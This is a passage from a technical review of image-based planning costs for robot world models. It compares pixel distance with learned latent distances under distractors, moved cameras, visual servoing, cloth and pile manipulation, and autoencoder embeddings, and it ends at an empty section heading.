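Training on cluttered images does not reliably work when the distractors resemble the target. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added up to eight moving distractors to three simulated tasks. The distractors were recoloured copies of the agent, the block or an entire robot scene, while the real target's motion and the goal stayed the same. With eight distractors, the existing planners kept on average only 42 per cent of their original success rate, even when the researchers trained each planner at the same level of distraction as in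 the test.

Their own planner kept 83.8 per cent. It receives a written description of the task, and its image encoder is trained to predict the embedding of a clean image from the matching cluttered image and that description. The other planners have neither the description nor the matching clean images. The comparison suggests that telling the system which object matters helps, but it is less informative about whether a planner could work that out from a goal image alone.

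An embedding can also leave out the objects if too little of the image changes with the robot's actions. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a pushing benchmark with several small objects, on which LeWorldModel succeeded in under 1 per cent of trials. Its embedding hardly changed with the robot's actions, and neither the pusher's position nor the objects' positions could be recovered from it. A scripted controller given the true positions solved every level, so the tasks were possible. The unmodified planner began to work once enough of the image changed with the actions.

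### A steadier cost that reached fewer goals

These results suggest that a cost could be judged by how little it reacts to distractors. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, using MiniGrid, a simple grid world where an agent walks to a goal while a blue ball moves on its own. In LeWorldModel's embedding, the ball's motion alone produced a squared change 38 per cent as large as the agent's motion did.

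They trained a projection of the embedding to keep the agent's motion and suppress the ball's. In each of 50 situations, they then varied the outside conditions while holding the agent, the goal image and 300 candidate action sequences fixed. A cost that ignores the ball should rank the 300 sequences the same way each time. In a separate run, they tested each cost with the cross-entropy planner on 50 goals. All four costs used learned estimates or embeddings, and none used pixel distance.

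| Planning cost | Same first action chosen | Pairs of sequences that swapped order | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the full embedding | 40% | 19.05% | 10/50 |
| Distance in the projected embedding | 90% | 5.29% | 6/50 |
| Projected embedding and estimated position | 72% | 5.54% | 5/50 |
| Estimated position only | 62% | 7.79% | 11/50 |

The projection made the planner's preferences much more stable, but the planner reached 6 of 50 goals with it and 10 without it. That difference could easily be chance, so the test does not show that the projection made planning worse, only that a large gain in stability brought no visible gain in success. Stability is not enough because a cost function that always ranked turning left first would be perfectly stable but would not guide the agent toward any particular goal.

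Success rose much more when Shi and colleagues stopped using latent distance as the planner's cost function. Their later planner estimates the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls, and searches for the shortest route between the agent and the goal. With the original embedding, which still included the ball, it reached the goal in 78.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 13.6 per cent for the cross-entropy planner. Adding the separated information about the agent and the ball raised this to 82.4 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. Giving the planner the ball information from a different episode left the average at 82.4 per cent. A drawback is that the position estimates need training images with labelled positions, and the researchers used 98,000 of them.

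## A changed camera viewpoint

Pixel distance subtracts colours at matching positions in two images, so it depends on each pixel showing the same place on the table in both. If the camera moves after someone takes the goal photograph, the subtraction compares one part of the table with another. A new box or a brighter lamp changes colours in the image, but each pixel still shows the same place.

When the camera moves, the table's texture no longer cancels between the two images. Suppose the table in the worked example has a fine grain whose brightness varies independently from pixel to pixel, with a variance of 0.01. While the camera stays still, the grain subtracts to zero. After a shift of one pixel, each subtraction involves two unrelated values, and their squared difference averages 0.02. Over 4,096 pixels this adds about 82 to the squared distance, compared with 18 for a fully misplaced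 object. A coarser pattern, such as broad stripes in wood, would increase the distance more gradually as the shift grows.

Nearly all of that 82 is the same for every action the robot could take, so it affects success thresholds more than the ranking of actions. The second effect does change the ranking. Suppose everything on the table now appears 6 pixels further left than in the photograph. To match the photograph, the robot has to put the object 6 pixels to the right of the intended place. If each pixel covers half a centimetre of table, the object ends up 3 centimetres off but adds nothing to the pixel distance. In the correct place, it would add 18, as much as if the robot had never touched it.

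A moved camera introduces a bias because it shifts the best match in the same direction on every attempt, whereas the disturbance from a second robot arm averages out over enough attempts. Searching longer or using a more accurate video-prediction model doesn't correct this bias and only makes the robot reach the wrong position more consistently.

### A fixed camera that someone bumps

A small bump to the camera can cause the error above. If the camera's 64 pixels span a 60-degree field of view, turning it by one degree shifts the middle of the image by about one pixel, so a 6-degree turn is enough. Higher resolution doesn't help, because the object's size and the shift, both measured in pixels, grow by the same factor.

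If the camera only turns, the change is fairly easy to correct, since software can estimate the shift from the background and undo it. Sliding the camera sideways is harder to correct because near things move further in the image than distant ones. With the same camera, a slide of 5 centimetres shifts a table one metre away by 2.8 pixels and a part of the arm 70 centimetres away by 4 pixels. No single shift aligns both, and the camera may also see surfaces that were hidden in the photograph.

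The pixel-tracking cost avoids the texture penalty, but it has the same bias if the user marked the destination before the bump, because that destination is also a position in the image.

Recent planners mostly avoid the problem by taking the goal image with the cameras they will use. *RoboJEPA* starts each real-robot episode by returning the arm to its home pose and recording the goal with the same side and wrist cameras that then guide the robot. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) also supplies goals from the three views that its planner uses. This leaves little time for a camera to get bumped, but someone has to arrange the finished scene in front of the robot's own cameras.

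### A goal photographed from somewhere else

A person might prefer to photograph the finished task with a phone, or to film themselves doing it. That image may then have no useful alignment with the robot's camera image, and the arrangement with the lowest pixel distance may not resemble the one in the picture. For this reason, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, reject direct tracking of pixel values when a robot imitates a person, and instead use an embedding trained to ignore the viewpoint.

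Their training data come from two people filming the same activity with smartphones. One holds a steady view while the other moves around. Let $x$ be an image from one phone, $x^+$ the image from the other phone at the same moment, and $x^-$ an image from a slightly different moment in the same recording. Training adjusts the network $f$ until

$$\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2+m<\|f(x)-f(x^-)\|^2 ,$$

where $m$ is a fixed margin. Pixel distance usually gives the opposite order, because neighbouring images from one phone look alike and simultaneous images from two phones don't. When someone pours water, the network can satisfy the condition by encoding the amount of water in the cup, which both phones show and which changes over time. The phones' positions don't help it, and neither do the background or lighting. Nobody has to label the water level.

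The robot then receives a single video of a person doing the task, filmed from an arbitrary viewpoint. If $v_t$ is the embedding of the video at time $t$ and $w_t$ that of the robot's camera image, the reward is

$$R_t=-\alpha\|w_t-v_t\|^2-\beta\sqrt{\epsilon+\|w_t-v_t\|^2} ,$$

with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and a small constant $\epsilon$. The squared term gives a strong signal when the embeddings are far apart but weakens near a match, where the second term keeps the robot improving. Since the reward compares the two recordings moment by moment, the robot also has to keep pace with the person.

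With this reward, a real robot learned to pour, and a simulated one learned to move plates in and out of a dish rack. Each task needed its own embedding and a collection of related videos, so the method can't use an arbitrary phone photograph as a goal. A version trained on single-camera video treats images at most 0.2 seconds apart as matching and images further apart in time as different. It works less well than the two-camera version.

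### When the robot carries the camera

If the camera is mounted on the robot, moving the robot changes the viewpoint, and matching the goal image can mean moving the camera to where that image was taken. The table's texture, which was a nuisance for a fixed camera, now shows where the camera is. Photometric visual servoing moves the camera to the goal viewpoint by minimising pixel differences.

Collewet and Marchand derive the camera's movement from the brightness slope at each pixel. If the brightness of each physical point stays constant, then

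$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial t}=-\nabla I^{\top}L_x\,v ,$$

where $v$ contains the camera's three sliding and three turning speeds, $L_x$ gives the resulting motion of a point at image position $x$, and $\nabla I$ is the brightness slope there. A pixel on a sharp edge changes a lot when the camera moves across the edge, while one in a plain area hardly changes. The 76,800 pixels therefore give 76,800 equations for only six unknowns.

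The cost still has narrow valleys. At a distance of 80 centimetres, for example, sliding the camera 1.4 centimetres sideways and turning it one degree to keep it aimed at the same spot leaves the middle of the image almost unchanged. The controller handles the valleys with

$$v=-\lambda\left(H+\mu\,\mathrm{diag}(H)\right)^{-1}L^{\top}e,\qquad H=L^{\top}L ,$$

where $e$ is the difference between the two images and $L$ stacks the equations of all the pixels. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall speed. A large $\mu$ first takes the camera down into a valley, and a smaller one then takes it along the valley to the goal. The standard Gauss–Newton method, which leaves out the $\mu$ term, also reached the goal in their comparison but took much longer and followed a shaky path.

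The method tolerated inaccurate depth values and changes to the scene. The controller used a depth of 80 centimetres for every point, yet the camera ended within 0.2 millimetres of its target position along each axis in a scene with a model castle about 30 centimetres tall. When someone moved an object through the scene by hand during the run, the camera still came within 2 millimetres, which is several times the usual error but small for most tasks. The object changed only some of the pixels, and the rest were enough to determine the camera's position.

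This precision is available only near the goal. The equations assume that the brightness slope at a pixel predicts how its colour will change, which holds only while the image shift is small compared with the details in the picture. Further away, the slopes may point in the wrong direction. With the random grain from the worked example, the cost is about 82 whether the shift is 2 pixels or 20, so the controller can't use it to determine which way to move. *Student Mixture Model Based Visual Servoing* (2020) notes that such methods need a large overlap between the current and goal images.

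Chen, Meng and Liu (2023), in *Direct Visual Servoing Based on Discrete Orthogonal Moments*, tested photometric servoing in three difficult simulated scenes. Without image noise, photometric servoing reached the goal in all three, but in one scene it took 1,590 steps, versus 137 for their own method. With noise, it stopped near the goal but visibly misaligned in every scene. Their method first compares broad patterns of brightness, which widens the range of convergence, and adds finer patterns as the camera gets closer. Their method converged in all six tests, although the researchers had to write their own versions of the competing methods.

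Other tests also found a limited range. Photometric servoing failed to converge on the benchmark scenes in *DeepMPCVS* (2021), even after many steps. In simulations for *A Closed-Loop Multi-perspective Visual Servoing Approach with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), direct servoing succeeded in 42.3 per cent of trials on average, while the learned method exceeded 97 per cent. These rates depend heavily on how far the camera starts from the goal, so they are not general success rates for pixel distance.

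*Defocus-based Direct Visual Servoing* also widens the range, by putting the lens out of focus to blur the image without any processing. *Deep metric learning for visual servoing* instead trains an embedding in which images lie close to the camera poses that produced them, to keep the precision of pixel comparison while relying less on a start near the goal.

A camera on the wrist is less suitable for judging whether an object is in the right place. Matching the goal view mainly requires matching the wrist's pose, so the robot can again get most of the reward by positioning its arm. A held object looks much the same to the camera wherever the robot carries it, so only the background shows whether the object has reached its destination.

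### Navigating to a photographed place

Image-goal navigation is the same problem at the scale of a building. A robot receives a photograph and has to reach the place where it was taken and face the same direction. The robot's starting view may show none of the surfaces in the photograph, so minimising pixel differences would give little guidance at first.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether predicted images help on 144 navigation tasks in simulated homes. A simple rule-based controller reached the goal in 2.1 per cent of tasks on its own, and in up to 22.9 per cent when it could compare predictions from a video generator trained on similar movements. A vision-language model reached the goal in 35.4 per cent of tasks on its own and in 40.3 per cent with an off-the-shelf video generator that had no such training, a gain of seven tasks.

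The distance used to score predictions also matters. Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, found that in their example, small changes to the correct plan barely changed DINO-WM's latent distance, so the cross-entropy method could settle on a wrong direction. They built a new planner and added a training step that disturbs a recorded action sequence by different amounts. This step trains the planning cost to rank the disturbed sequences by how far their paths stray from the recorded path.

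The table shows average errors over six planned steps, measured against recorded robot journeys. The first three rows use features from the same pretrained network.

| System | Direction error | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 20.3° | 3.47 m |
| New planner before ranking | 9.1° | 1.12 m |
| New planner after ranking | 7.6° | 0.99 m |
| Navigation World Models, which predicts images | 14.6° | 1.04 m |
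| NoMaD, a policy that does not predict | 9.1° | 0.88 m |

Most of the improvement over DINO-WM came from a better prediction network and training it on its own earlier predictions, before the ranking step. Ranking reduced both errors further. Training the network only to separate the correct action sequence from reordered versions instead raised the direction error from 9.1 to 13.8 degrees. A planner has to pick the closer of two wrong plans, and learning to separate both from the correct one doesn't teach that comparison. The image-predicting system differs in too many ways for this comparison to test pixel distance.

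### How far current planners tolerate a moved camera

A moved camera can cause errors even when the goal and current images line up perfectly, because the planner may predict the robot's movements wrongly from the new viewpoint. *V-JEPA 2* reports this problem. Its planner receives commands in the robot's coordinates but not the camera's position, so it has to infer from the image which way each command will move the arm, even though the robot's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand and kept the one that worked best for all their experiments.

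They then measured the sensitivity by placing the camera at angles from about 35 to 85 degrees around the table, where 0 degrees is at the robot's base and 90 degrees is to its left. At each position the arm made 200 random horizontal movements. The planner used the images from before and after each movement to infer which action best explained the change. The inferred actions differed from the real ones by about 1.6 centimetres on average, for movements of roughly 5 centimetres.

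Most of this error was a rotation of the planned direction of movement, and the rotation changed almost linearly with the camera's angle. An error of 30 degrees, for example, would turn a 5-centimetre step towards a distant goal into 4.3 centimetres of progress and 2.5 centimetres of sideways movement. The robot can still reach the goal because it replans after each step. In the reaching tests it came within 4 centimetres of its goal, though by a less direct route. Grasping has a lower tolerance for such errors.

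The researchers suggest a correction that requires no labels. The robot would make random movements, calculate the rotation that best aligns them with the inferred actions, and rotate all later commands by that amount. The researchers did not use this correction in their robot experiments, so its effect on success rates remains untested. Even with the correction, a goal photograph taken from an old viewpoint would remain misaligned with the camera's current view.

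*DUET-DINO* (2026) tested a planner on reaching for a banana after moving the side camera by up to 20 centimetres horizontally and 10 centimetres vertically, and turning it by up to 11.5 degrees about each axis. Over 30 runs, planning from the side view alone was sensitive to these changes, and adding a wrist view made it more robust. Moving the side camera doesn't change the wrist camera's position relative to the gripper, so one of the two views remains familiar.

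Photometric servoing shows how pixel distance behaves when the goal is a camera position, but the recent planner tests use latent distances. None of this work measures how often a robot minimising pixel distance still puts an object in the right place after the camera has been moved by known amounts from where the goal photograph was taken. The expected bias follows from geometry, but its effect on success rates is unknown.

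More measurements exist for policies that follow written instructions instead of goal images. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that unfamiliar camera positions lowered the success rate of π0.5, an established robot policy, by 16 percentage points in one simulated benchmark. The paper's own policy, designed for different camera arrangements, lost 0.8 points. Large changes remain difficult. In *ViewDreamer* (2026), a policy built on a model trained for varied viewpoints succeeded in 44.1 per cent of trials after the camera had moved more than 30 degrees around the scene, and the comparison policy succeeded in 24.6 per cent. Both exceeded 98 per cent on the standard version of the benchmark.

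*Homeward* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and redraws each camera image as it would look from the training viewpoint. Its method preserves details that an earlier view-synthesis method blurred or omitted. A similar method could redraw a goal photograph from the robot's current viewpoint, but the alignment would have to be very accurate for pixel distance to work. With the fine grain in the worked example, a redrawn table one pixel out of place would still add the full 82.

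## Tasks on which pixel distance works

If the camera and surroundings have not changed since the goal photograph, recreating the photographed arrangement brings pixel distance to zero, and any scene that looks different has a larger distance. Learned scores lack this guarantee. A classifier can score a wrong arrangement above the right one, and an embedding can map two visibly different scenes to nearly the same vector.

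Pixel distance also needs no training, so it works immediately with an object the robot has never seen. It has no reward network whose mistakes a reinforcement learner could exploit. The formula has its own weaknesses, such as giving a higher reward when the robot hides an object, but anyone can calculate them in advance.

### Large objects and short distances

The worked example was hard for pixel distance because the object was small. Suppose the robot instead has to move a square cloth 40 pixels wide, with the same contrast of 0.5. Each pixel of sideways error now adds 20 to the squared distance, twice as much as a pixel of arm error. The flat region also disappears because any two positions of the cloth overlap in an image 64 pixels wide. The distance therefore keeps falling as the cloth approaches its destination.

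A small object can have the same advantage if it starts close enough to overlap its destination. Latent distance often depends on a nearby start too. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied LeWorldModel in a simulated two-room environment. For one goal, the rank correlation between latent distance and true path length was 0.91 for positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over all positions. Planning succeeded in about 91 per cent of trials with goals 25 steps away and in 27 per cent with goals 75 steps away.

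A system can shorten the distance to each target by planning a route first. *WorldPlanner* (2025) searches for a sequence of states that brings a T-shaped block to the centre of a board, and a separate controller then follows it. Each target is close to the current image, so the controller needs only a plain distance between DINOv2 features of the whole image.

### Pushing with perfect predictions

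The video-prediction benchmark VP2 shows how well pixel distance can work in favourable conditions. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) introduced it to compare prediction models by how well a robot plans with them. VP2 keeps the planner, tasks and objective functions fixed and changes only the model.

In 100 of the 310 tasks, an arm in the robosuite simulator pushes a large cube, a small cube, a cylinder or a sphere. At each step, the planner samples 200 action sequences, much as the cross-entropy method does, and scores each one by summing the plain pixel error between the goal image and each of the next ten predicted images. The simulator's true state, not the image, determines whether a trial counts as a success.

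The other 210 tasks use RoboDesk, a simulated desk with buttons, a drawer, a sliding door and blocks. Tian and colleagues found that planning improved on these tasks when they added a success classifier to the pixel error. They trained one classifier per task on 2,500 recordings, labeled using the simulator's reward. The cost function weights the classifier's raw output by 10 and the pixel error by 0.5.

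They also ran the planner with the simulator in place of a learned model, to separate bad predictions from bad cost functions or weak search. *ORV* (2025), which introduces a newer video model, lists those results beside the success rates of five learned models.

| Task | Cost | Perfect predictions | Best learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing objects (robosuite) | Pixel error | 93.5% | 82.6% |
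| Blue button | Pixel error and classifier | 100% | 96.7% |
| Green button | Pixel error and classifier | 96.7% | 85.6% |
| Red button | Pixel error and classifier | 90% | 93.2% |
| Upright block off the desk | Pixel error and classifier | 90% | 62.2% |
| Drawer | Pixel error and classifier | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| Sliding door | Pixel error and classifier | 71.7% | 35.3% |
| Flat block off the desk | Pixel error and classifier | 13.3% | 9.2% |

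Only the first row tests pixel distance alone, and its 93.5 per cent is a strong result. A trained classifier doesn't guarantee success. On the flat block, the planner nearly always failed even with perfect predictions, so the fault must lie in the cost or the search. *ORV* leaves this task out of its 88.4 per cent average for perfect predictions.

The pushing result looks very different from that of Hu and colleagues, who also used perfect predictions but found that pixel distance succeeded in 16 per cent of pushes. The robots and tolerances differ, but the goal images probably explain much of the gap. Hu and colleagues left the robot out of their goal images, whereas Tian and colleagues took theirs from recordings of the robot at work to make sure that every goal was reachable. The arm should therefore appear in these images in a pose that helps to complete the task.

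With learned models, the accuracy of the predictions matters more than how realistic they look. When Tian and colleagues trained a model called FitVid with a heavy emphasis on realism, its score on a standard measure of video quality improved, but its success rate at pushing fell from 65 to 35 per cent. One model on the RoboDesk tasks generated crisp images in which the sliding door moved by itself, an error that pixel distance cannot detect.

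The search method also affected success. With one of the learned models, the standard sampling planner succeeded in 80 per cent of pushes. A planner that improved its samples by following gradients reached 87 per cent, and one that used only gradients reached 48 per cent. The low result for gradients alone is consistent with a cost function that has flat regions, although gradients computed through a video-prediction model can be misleading for other reasons.

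VP2 is still used. *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models* (2025) tests its models on all seven RoboDesk tasks with the benchmark's classifiers.

### Smoothing and folding cloth

Pixel distance works well for smoothing cloth. Suppose a crumpled cloth lies entirely inside the square it would fill when smooth. Each pixel of bare table inside that square adds the same amount to the squared distance, so the squared distance is proportional to the uncovered area, and minimising it is the same task as smoothing the cloth. For the 40-pixel cloth, covering another tenth of the square lowers the squared distance by 40.

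Hoque, Seita and colleagues (2020) used a pixel-distance cost for planning in *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Multi-Step, Multi-Task Fabric Manipulation*. An overhead camera supplied 56 × 56 images with red, green, blue and depth values at each pixel. The cost was the Euclidean distance between the last predicted image and the goal image across all four channels. In each action, the robot grasped a point on the fabric, lifted it, pulled, let go and waited for the fabric to settle. The planner therefore compared images of fabric at rest, so holding the arm in a particular pose would not have lowered the cost.

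The researchers trained the prediction model on about 105,000 random actions in simulation. To choose each real or simulated action, the planner ran ten rounds of 2,000 samples, with plans of up to five actions. They compared the planner with an imitation learner trained on a similar number of actions, whose demonstrator had access to the true shape of the fabric. The table gives the average share of the square that the fabric covered at the end.

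| Starting state | Coverage at start | Pixel planner, simulated | Imitation, simulated | Pixel planner, real | Imitation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 78% | 92.5% | 94.3% | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Medium | about 58% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 87.1% | 84.2% |
| Hard | about 41% | 89.3% | 88.6% | 75.6% | 75.2% |

The planner matched the imitation learner without any demonstrations, even though its cost function did not include coverage. Simulated trials stopped once coverage passed 92 per cent, which limits the scores for the easy starts. The planner was slower, averaging 8.3 actions from an easy start in simulation, compared with 3.3 for the imitation learner. The physical trials used a da Vinci surgical robot, with only five planner trials per difficulty level, so the small leads there mean little.

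For folding, Hoque and colleagues kept the same prediction model and changed the goal image to a picture of the fabric folded into a triangle. In simulation, the planner succeeded in 10 of 20 trials when the cost used only colour differences, which is plain pixel distance. It succeeded in 18 of 20 with both colour and depth, and in none with depth alone. The two sides of the fabric had different shades, so the colour comparison gave some information about which side was on top.

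A goal with two overlapping folds was harder. The planner reached it in 8 of 20 trials, and 7 of those 8 had the folds in the right order. In many of the failures, the robot narrowly missed a corner of the fabric, but the model had predicted the result of a successful grasp. A better distance measure would not have prevented those errors.

The real robot did not produce a clean fold in any of four attempts, one for each diagonal, although it tended to pull the fabric in the right direction. The same actions folded the simulated fabric reasonably well, so Hoque and colleagues blame the robot's imprecise grasping and differences between simulated and real fabric.

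### Pushing piles of small pieces

A pile of chopped carrots also covers a large area, but a goal photograph would ask for too much, since it fixes the place of every piece. Suh and Tedrake (2020), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Visual Foresight*, used a target region instead. Software first removed the background, leaving an image in which only the carrots were bright. If $I_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$ and $d_p$ is its distance from the target region, the cost is

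$$V=\frac{\sum_p d_p I_p}{\sum_p I_p}.$$

The cost is the average distance of the carrot pixels from the target region. It is computed directly from pixels and needs no training, but it measures how far the carrots have to move, whereas pixel distance measures how much the colours differ. Pushing even one piece closer lowers the cost, so it has no flat region outside the target, and the controller could choose the push with the lowest predicted cost, one push at a time.

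For each prediction model, Suh and Tedrake plotted how quickly the cost fell over ten simulated runs and five real ones, but they did not report success rates. A linear model, which multiplies the 32 × 32 image by a learned matrix, brought the carrots into the region both in simulation and on the real robot. One neural network failed in simulation, and another succeeded there but failed on the real robot.

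The networks sometimes predicted that a push would make carrots disappear. The formula rewards that error. If one piece is 20 pixels from the region and another is 4 pixels away, the cost is 12. If the farther piece vanishes from the prediction, the cost drops to 4 without any useful push.

### Paying only for an exact match

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), Lin, Baweja and Held based the reward on whether the pixel distance is zero, the one value that is hard to misinterpret. The robot receives +1 if its camera image is identical to the goal image and −1 otherwise, even if the arrangement is nearly perfect.

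They chose such a strict rule because false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. A false negative withholds the reward from a good arrangement, which slows learning, but the robot can still earn the reward in other good arrangements. A false positive rewards a bad arrangement and encourages the robot to return to it. Lin and colleagues tested this on a simulated reaching task by flipping some rewards at random. The robot still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as false rewards became more common.

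A threshold on pixel distance can produce false positives that are worse than random ones, because a reinforcement learner can learn to exploit an error that occurs every time. In the worked example, the distance is 9 when the object has left the picture, so a threshold of 10 counts this as a success.

Two real camera images are almost never identical, so the strict rule would normally give no positive reward. Goal relabelling solves this. For 45 per cent of the training samples, the software replaces the goal with the image the robot has just reached, so the two match exactly and the reward is +1. For another 45 per cent it uses a later image from the same attempt, and for the remaining 10 per cent it keeps the original goal. In both of these cases, the reward is almost always −1.

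Although the reward has no slope, the learned value function does. If the robot needs $d$ more steps to reach the goal and then stays there, the value is

$$Q=\frac{2\gamma^d-1}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.98$, the value is 50 at the goal, about 32 at ten steps away and about 17 at twenty. It is lower when more actions are still needed, which is the information the robot needs. A smooth reward therefore matters less than it seems, provided the learner can pass information back from real successes.

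A second correction deals with false negatives. If a sample has a reward of −1 but is almost at the goal according to the value function, the software discards it as a probable mistake. In the example, the cut-off is a value of 49.

The strict rule may make the robot take longer than necessary, because it aims for the exact image when any of several arrangements would do. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on this delay. For example, if the nearest acceptable arrangement is 10 steps away, and the robot can get from any acceptable arrangement to any other in at most 3, the best policy under the strict reward needs at most 13 steps to succeed.

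The method performed nearly as well as a learner rewarded using the true state, both in simulation, including a rope-pushing task, and on a real Sawyer arm that had to reach positions shown in colour and depth images. The real task involved only the arm, so it doesn't show how the method handles a small object beside a large robot. The guarantee of no false positives also holds only if the image reveals the full state. If the arm hides a cup, two images can be identical even though the cup is in different places.

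### Simple distances at Waterloo and in a recent planner

Researchers at the University of Waterloo used reinforcement learning to train robots to reach goal images, and reported that simple image distances were sufficient for a variety of manipulation tasks. The tests included simulations and a physical Kinova Gen3 arm. The project's description does not name the distances, but a master's thesis from the same university makes matching claims and probably describes the same work.

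In the thesis *Learning-Free Methods for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Van de Kleut (2021) calls negative raw pixel distance a strong baseline. A second reward, the Euclidean distance between features from a convolutional network with random, untrained weights, did better than learned embeddings such as those from variational autoencoders. Such a network combines neighbouring pixels before the comparison, which may make the reward less sensitive to small shifts. Improvements over pixel distance are therefore not necessarily due to training.

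Pixel differences can also help a planner that scores plans by another measure. *DDP-WM* (2026) subtracts the current image from the goal image to find the regions that differ, then compares learned features only in those regions. If the arm starts in its goal pose and only the object is out of place, the arm can move without penalty, except where it covers the object's starting or goal position. But if the planner recomputes the regions after the arm has moved, they will include the arm.

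### A checklist

Pixel distance is a reasonable choice when:

- the camera and lighting are as they were in the goal photograph, and nothing irrelevant moves;
- the arm is out of both images, or the goal image shows it in a pose that helps to complete the task;
- the object outweighs other possible differences in area times squared contrast;
- the object overlaps its destination at the start, or the planner can predict far enough ahead to make it overlap;
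- the person wants the arrangement in the photograph, and not just any arrangement of the same kind.

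## Embeddings trained to reconstruct images

Pixel distance works worst as a reward when a small cup is far from its destination, because small movements of the cup then leave the pixel distance unchanged, and the arm's position affects it more than the cup's does. A reward computed from the cup's coordinates would have neither problem. An autoencoder trained on unlabelled images might learn something like these coordinates, and several robot systems have used the distance between autoencoder embeddings as their reward.

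### Autoencoders and the imagined-goals reward

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which turns an image into an embedding, and a decoder network, which turns the embedding back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstructed image match the original, often by lowering the mean squared error between their pixels. The embedding is too short to hold a copy of the image, so the encoder has to exploit regularities, such as the arm's pixels moving together. The reward uses only the encoder.

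A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a penalty. For each number $i$ in the embedding, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$. Training draws a value from the Gaussian they define, and the decoder has to restore the image from these noisy values. Training minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\sum_i\tfrac12\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right).$$

The second term is zero when every $\mu_i$ is 0 and every $\sigma_i$ is 1, and the embedding then contains no information about the image. Every detail the encoder keeps raises this term, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the increase. The standard VAE has $\beta=1$. Researchers call a network with another value a β-VAE.

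Nair and colleagues used $\beta=5$ and found that values from about 1 to 10 worked. They first recorded images while the robot moved at random, 10,000 for most of their simulated tasks, and trained the VAE on them. The reward for camera image $s$ and goal image $g$ is

$$r=-\lVert e(s)-e(g)\rVert ,$$

where $e$ gives the encoder's means. The policy also receives embeddings instead of images. During practice, the software draws random embeddings and uses them as goals, which are the "imagined goals" of the paper's title.

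The researchers also tried dividing each difference by the encoder's spread, so that the reward rises with the probability of the goal embedding given the current image. The plain distance worked better. They suspect that very small spreads made some rewards enormous.

### How compression can remove the flat region

The noise in a VAE favours embeddings that place similar images close together. Suppose one number in the embedding records where the square object from the worked example lies along a row, and noise changes that number slightly. If neighbouring values stand for neighbouring positions, the decoder draws the object about a pixel off, which adds 3 to the squared error. If values were assigned to positions at random, the decoder would often draw the object where it doesn't overlap its true position, which adds 18. Training therefore favours a number that rises steadily as the object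 moves across the table.

Latent distance then keeps growing as the object gets further from its destination, so it has no flat region.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) examined this with images of a soft blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. Small steps through the embedding moved the blob by small, consistent amounts, and even the standard VAE behaved this way across much of its embedding space. The paper argues that position is the most valuable thing to encode, because the pixel match drops sharply if the decoder draws the blob even a few pixels off.

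But the noise mainly constrains neighbouring positions. The embedding's path as the object crosses the table can still curve back on itself and bring two distant positions close together. This may be why the reconstruction embedding that Zhao and colleagues tested put the far ball position closer than the near one.

*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) is more sceptical. It measured distances at several layers of a trained β-VAE and found that they corresponded to pixel distances in the dataset. According to the paper, a β-VAE can learn position as a neat coordinate by accident, because pixel distances in the dataset happen to follow position. This would work badly for a small object on a large table, since most pairs of its positions are the same pixel distance apart.

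### What a pixel loss leaves out

The training loss is a pixel error, so area times squared contrast affects what the embedding contains. In the worked example, a decoder that leaves out the object has a squared error of 9, the same as one that draws the arm 0.9 pixels out of place. An encoder with limited capacity therefore reduces the loss as much by correcting that small arm error as by recording the object.

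Drawing the object in the wrong place adds 18 to the reconstruction error, which is worse than leaving it out. If the embedding doesn't contain the object's position, the decoder therefore minimizes its error by drawing a bare table or a faint smear. The reward is then the same wherever the object lies, even at its destination. Pixel distance at least falls once the object overlaps its destination.

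*Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss* (2020) uses a simple pattern to illustrate the problem. A copy of the pattern shifted sideways by one pixel has a higher pixel loss than an image filled with the pattern's average colour, although a person would probably call the shifted copy more accurate.

Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, call the loss of small objects "object vanishing". They studied Dreamer, a system that learns to predict VAE-style embeddings and trains a policy on the predictions. On several simulated tasks, its decoder failed to draw small or thin objects in their correct positions, although the tasks depended on them. Okada and Taniguchi removed the decoder and trained the network to tell the embeddings of different images apart. Their version scored best on five difficult tasks where objects had vanished. They also added a simpler prediction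 network and random image cropping, and report that both were essential. An earlier version of Dreamer without a decoder had performed much worse than the original, so removing the pixel loss is not enough by itself.

The same loss can preserve irrelevant detail. In *World Models* (2018), a VAE reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of one video game but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered in a racing game. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) reports that on Atari games, the decoded images showed no foreground and most game states had nearly the same embedding. A latent-distance reward would then be almost constant.

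Small size does not always have this effect. *StarWM* (2026) shrank the simulated walking and running figures in two tasks to a quarter of their area, and DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, still learned about as well as with full-size figures when the scene was clean. This shows that a small figure need not prevent learning, but it doesn't test latent distance as a reward, because DreamerV3 learns from the task's own reward.

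### The 2018 comparison of rewards

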